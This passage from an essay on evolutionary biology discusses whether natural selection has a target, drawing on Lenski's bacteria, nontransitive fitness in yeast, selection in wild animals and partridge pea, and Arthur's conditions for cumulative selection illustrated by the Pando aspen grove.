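where w is relative fitness and t is the number of generations. With a = 0.095 and b = 0.005, which come close to the measured averages, the formula gives 1.36 after 5,000 generations and 1.69 after 50,000. So about half of the gain came in the first tenth of the time. But the formula has no maximum, and if it is right, the bacteria will keep improving ever more slowly instead of approaching some final state.

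This is strong evidence for an outcome definition, since twelve separate populations all moved the same way under steady conditions. But the researchers chose the measure, which compares the bacteria with an ancestor that has been in a freezer for decades. In the flasks, the bacteria compete with their contemporaries. And because the daily dilution limits growth to about a hundredfold, the average number of descendants per cell has hardly changed. The curve would have been the same if someone with a list of desirable genes had secretly chosen the cells to transfer. We can reject that explanation because we know how the researchers transfer the cells.

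Whether a population appears to have become fitter can also depend on which competitor it is measured against. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied one of about 600 yeast populations that had evolved in the laboratory for 1,000 generations. They took clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 and made them compete in pairs. The intermediate clone was 3.8 per cent fitter than the early one, and the late clone was 1.2 per cent fitter than the intermediate one. If these advantages added up, the late clone would have been 5 per cent fitter than the early one, but it often lost to the early clone unless it started out common enough.

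The reason was a virus inside the yeast cells. In the early clone, the virus makes a toxin that kills other yeast and also protects its own host. By generation 335 the virus no longer made the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer protected its host either. Losing the protection did no harm while no neighbours made toxin, but it was a serious weakness when Buskirk and colleagues brought back the early clone. After they removed the virus from the early clone, the late one was 4.3 per cent fitter at every starting ratio.

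The toxin disappeared because the viruses competed within each yeast cell. A cell contains about a hundred virus particles, and variants that made no toxin displaced the others, with no measurable effect on the yeast. Selection therefore favoured better yeast and better viruses at the same time, but the combination did badly against the ancestor. About half of 142 similar populations lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about a tenth also lost their protection from the toxin. The same reversal may have happened in some of these, but Buskirk and colleagues traced it in only one.

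Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, take this as confirmation that selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if we measure fitness against the early clone, but the late clone's lineage kept winning against the competitors it had at the time. When the early clone is common enough to beat the late one, we can't give each of the three clones a single number so that the clone with the higher number always wins, just as we can't for rock, paper and scissors. Anyone who says that selection aims at competitive success would have to specify the competitors.

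This may be a common problem. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* used the measured advantages of two strains over a third to predict how the two would do against each other. In several combinations the result clearly differed from the prediction, typically by around 20 per cent. So Lenski's curve describes how well later bacteria do against the ancestor, but we can't infer from it that each generation would beat all the earlier ones.

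### Selection in wild populations

Most wild populations have no frozen ancestors, so biologists have to estimate the effect of selection in another way. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues used Fisher's theorem in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (2022). Under this theorem, the additive genetic variance in relative fitness equals the proportional increase in mean fitness due to selection. They combined long-term studies of 19 bird and mammal populations, which lasted 11 to 63 years and included 249,430 individuals. They measured an animal's fitness as the number of offspring it produced in its life, whether or not those offspring survived.

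The method compares how many offspring relatives have. If the numbers are more similar among close relatives than distant ones, after accounting for factors such as inbreeding, year of birth and having the same mother, the extra similarity is evidence of genetic differences in fitness. Many animals die young without breeding and a few have very many offspring, so Bonnet and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for many zeros.

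The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.497, with a median of 0.10. The average was 0.185, about double that of earlier studies, but with a wide margin of error, from 0.088 to 0.303. Roughly half of the populations showed clear evidence of some genetic variance. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022), however, analysed 28 years of data on about 6,000 common terns and estimated the genetic variance in lifetime fitness as effectively zero, though with high uncertainty.

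If the median of 0.10 stayed constant and nothing opposed selection, mean fitness would rise by 10 per cent each generation and be 2.6 times as high after ten generations. The populations would then have grown exponentially, but none did. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that mutation, immigration or changes in the environment must have cancelled the gains. Fisher's sense of "environment" includes the other members of the population. The estimates are therefore compatible both with animals that keep up with a worsening climate and with animals that get better only at taking food or territory from one another, like the birds in Cooke's model of clutch size.

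Bonnet and colleagues inferred this cancellation, but Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, measured changes in mean fitness directly. They studied three populations of partridge pea, an annual plant, in Minnesota and Iowa. They crossed plants in a greenhouse and sowed seeds from the same set of families near the original sites in three successive years. In the second and third years, they also sowed the offspring of the previous year's plants among them. They measured fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed sown. Because the parental families and offspring grew side by side, the team could separate genetic changes from changes in the weather.

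At one Minnesota site, the parental families averaged 2.72 seeds in 2015. Weighting each family by how many seeds it produced raises this average to 3.12, so selection contributed +0.40. The same families averaged 1.40 in 2016, so the worse year contributed −1.32. Together, these two effects would have given the offspring an average of about 1.81. The offspring averaged 2.08, and neither selection nor the average effect of the year explains the +0.27 difference. At the Iowa site a year later, the unexplained part was −1.15.

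Shaw and colleagues report that the contribution of selection was statistically clear in all but one case, though generally well below what Fisher's theorem predicted. But this contribution is the variance among families divided by their mean, so it can't be negative, and a positive value alone is not surprising. A harder test is whether the offspring did better than the parental families grown beside them in the same year. By the published averages, they did better in three of the six cases and worse in the other three. Part of this may be due to how the seeds were produced, because the parental seeds came from hand-pollinated plants in a greenhouse and the offspring seeds came from plants in the field. Shaw and colleagues also found that many families did well in one year and poorly in the next, so selection in one year could favour families badly suited to the following one.

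Unlike Lenski's bacteria, these plants and animals live in changing conditions, and selection can be strong without reliably raising their mean fitness. Their pedigrees and seed counts are no direct evidence of whether the process encodes a target, since a farmer breeding a herd for milk could record similar figures.

### Selection without a population

All of these studies compare individuals that reproduce. Arthur argues that neither reproduction nor a population is necessary. His combination lock is a single object that never makes a copy of itself, yet it reaches the line from *Hamlet* by keeping its correct letters. He proposes that a system undergoes cumulative selection on its features if it meets three conditions:

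- its features vary randomly over time;
- some of its states last longer than others;
- the variation isn't so fast that the system loses its gains before it can build on them.

He presents Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as a special case, in which the system is a whole population and its state is its mix of traits. A sieve that sorts gravel doesn't qualify, because it only filters stones that are already there.

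His best biological example is Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares whose trunks all grow from one root system. New trunks come up in varying places, and those in good soil tend to last longer. They also come up within 30 or 40 metres of an existing trunk, so a patch of good soil gradually fills up. If new trunks could appear anywhere, each would land in good soil only by luck. This seems a fair description of how the grove comes to fit its site, and the process requires no map of the soil. But the adaptation is modest compared with an eye, since the only changes that accumulate are in the position and density of the trunks.

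The lock itself is weaker evidence, because it depends on a stored line. Arthur says he uses a specific target to calculate how long a complex result would take, and isn't claiming that evolution searches for one. But in the lock, correct letters last longer only because the model checks them against the line. To apply the model to a real system, we have to find something else that makes some states last longer, such as good soil.

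Arthur wonders whether his three conditions might describe too many processes. Even a ball in a valley seems to meet them if someone shakes the ground gently, because its position varies randomly and it stays longer near the bottom. Arthur also applies the conditions to a neural network whose training algorithm makes small random changes guided by a loss function, a formula for the network's errors. The programmer writes that formula and the algorithm uses it at every step, whereas Pando has no such formula. Since the network and Pando both meet the conditions, we can't tell from the conditions alone whether a process encodes its target.
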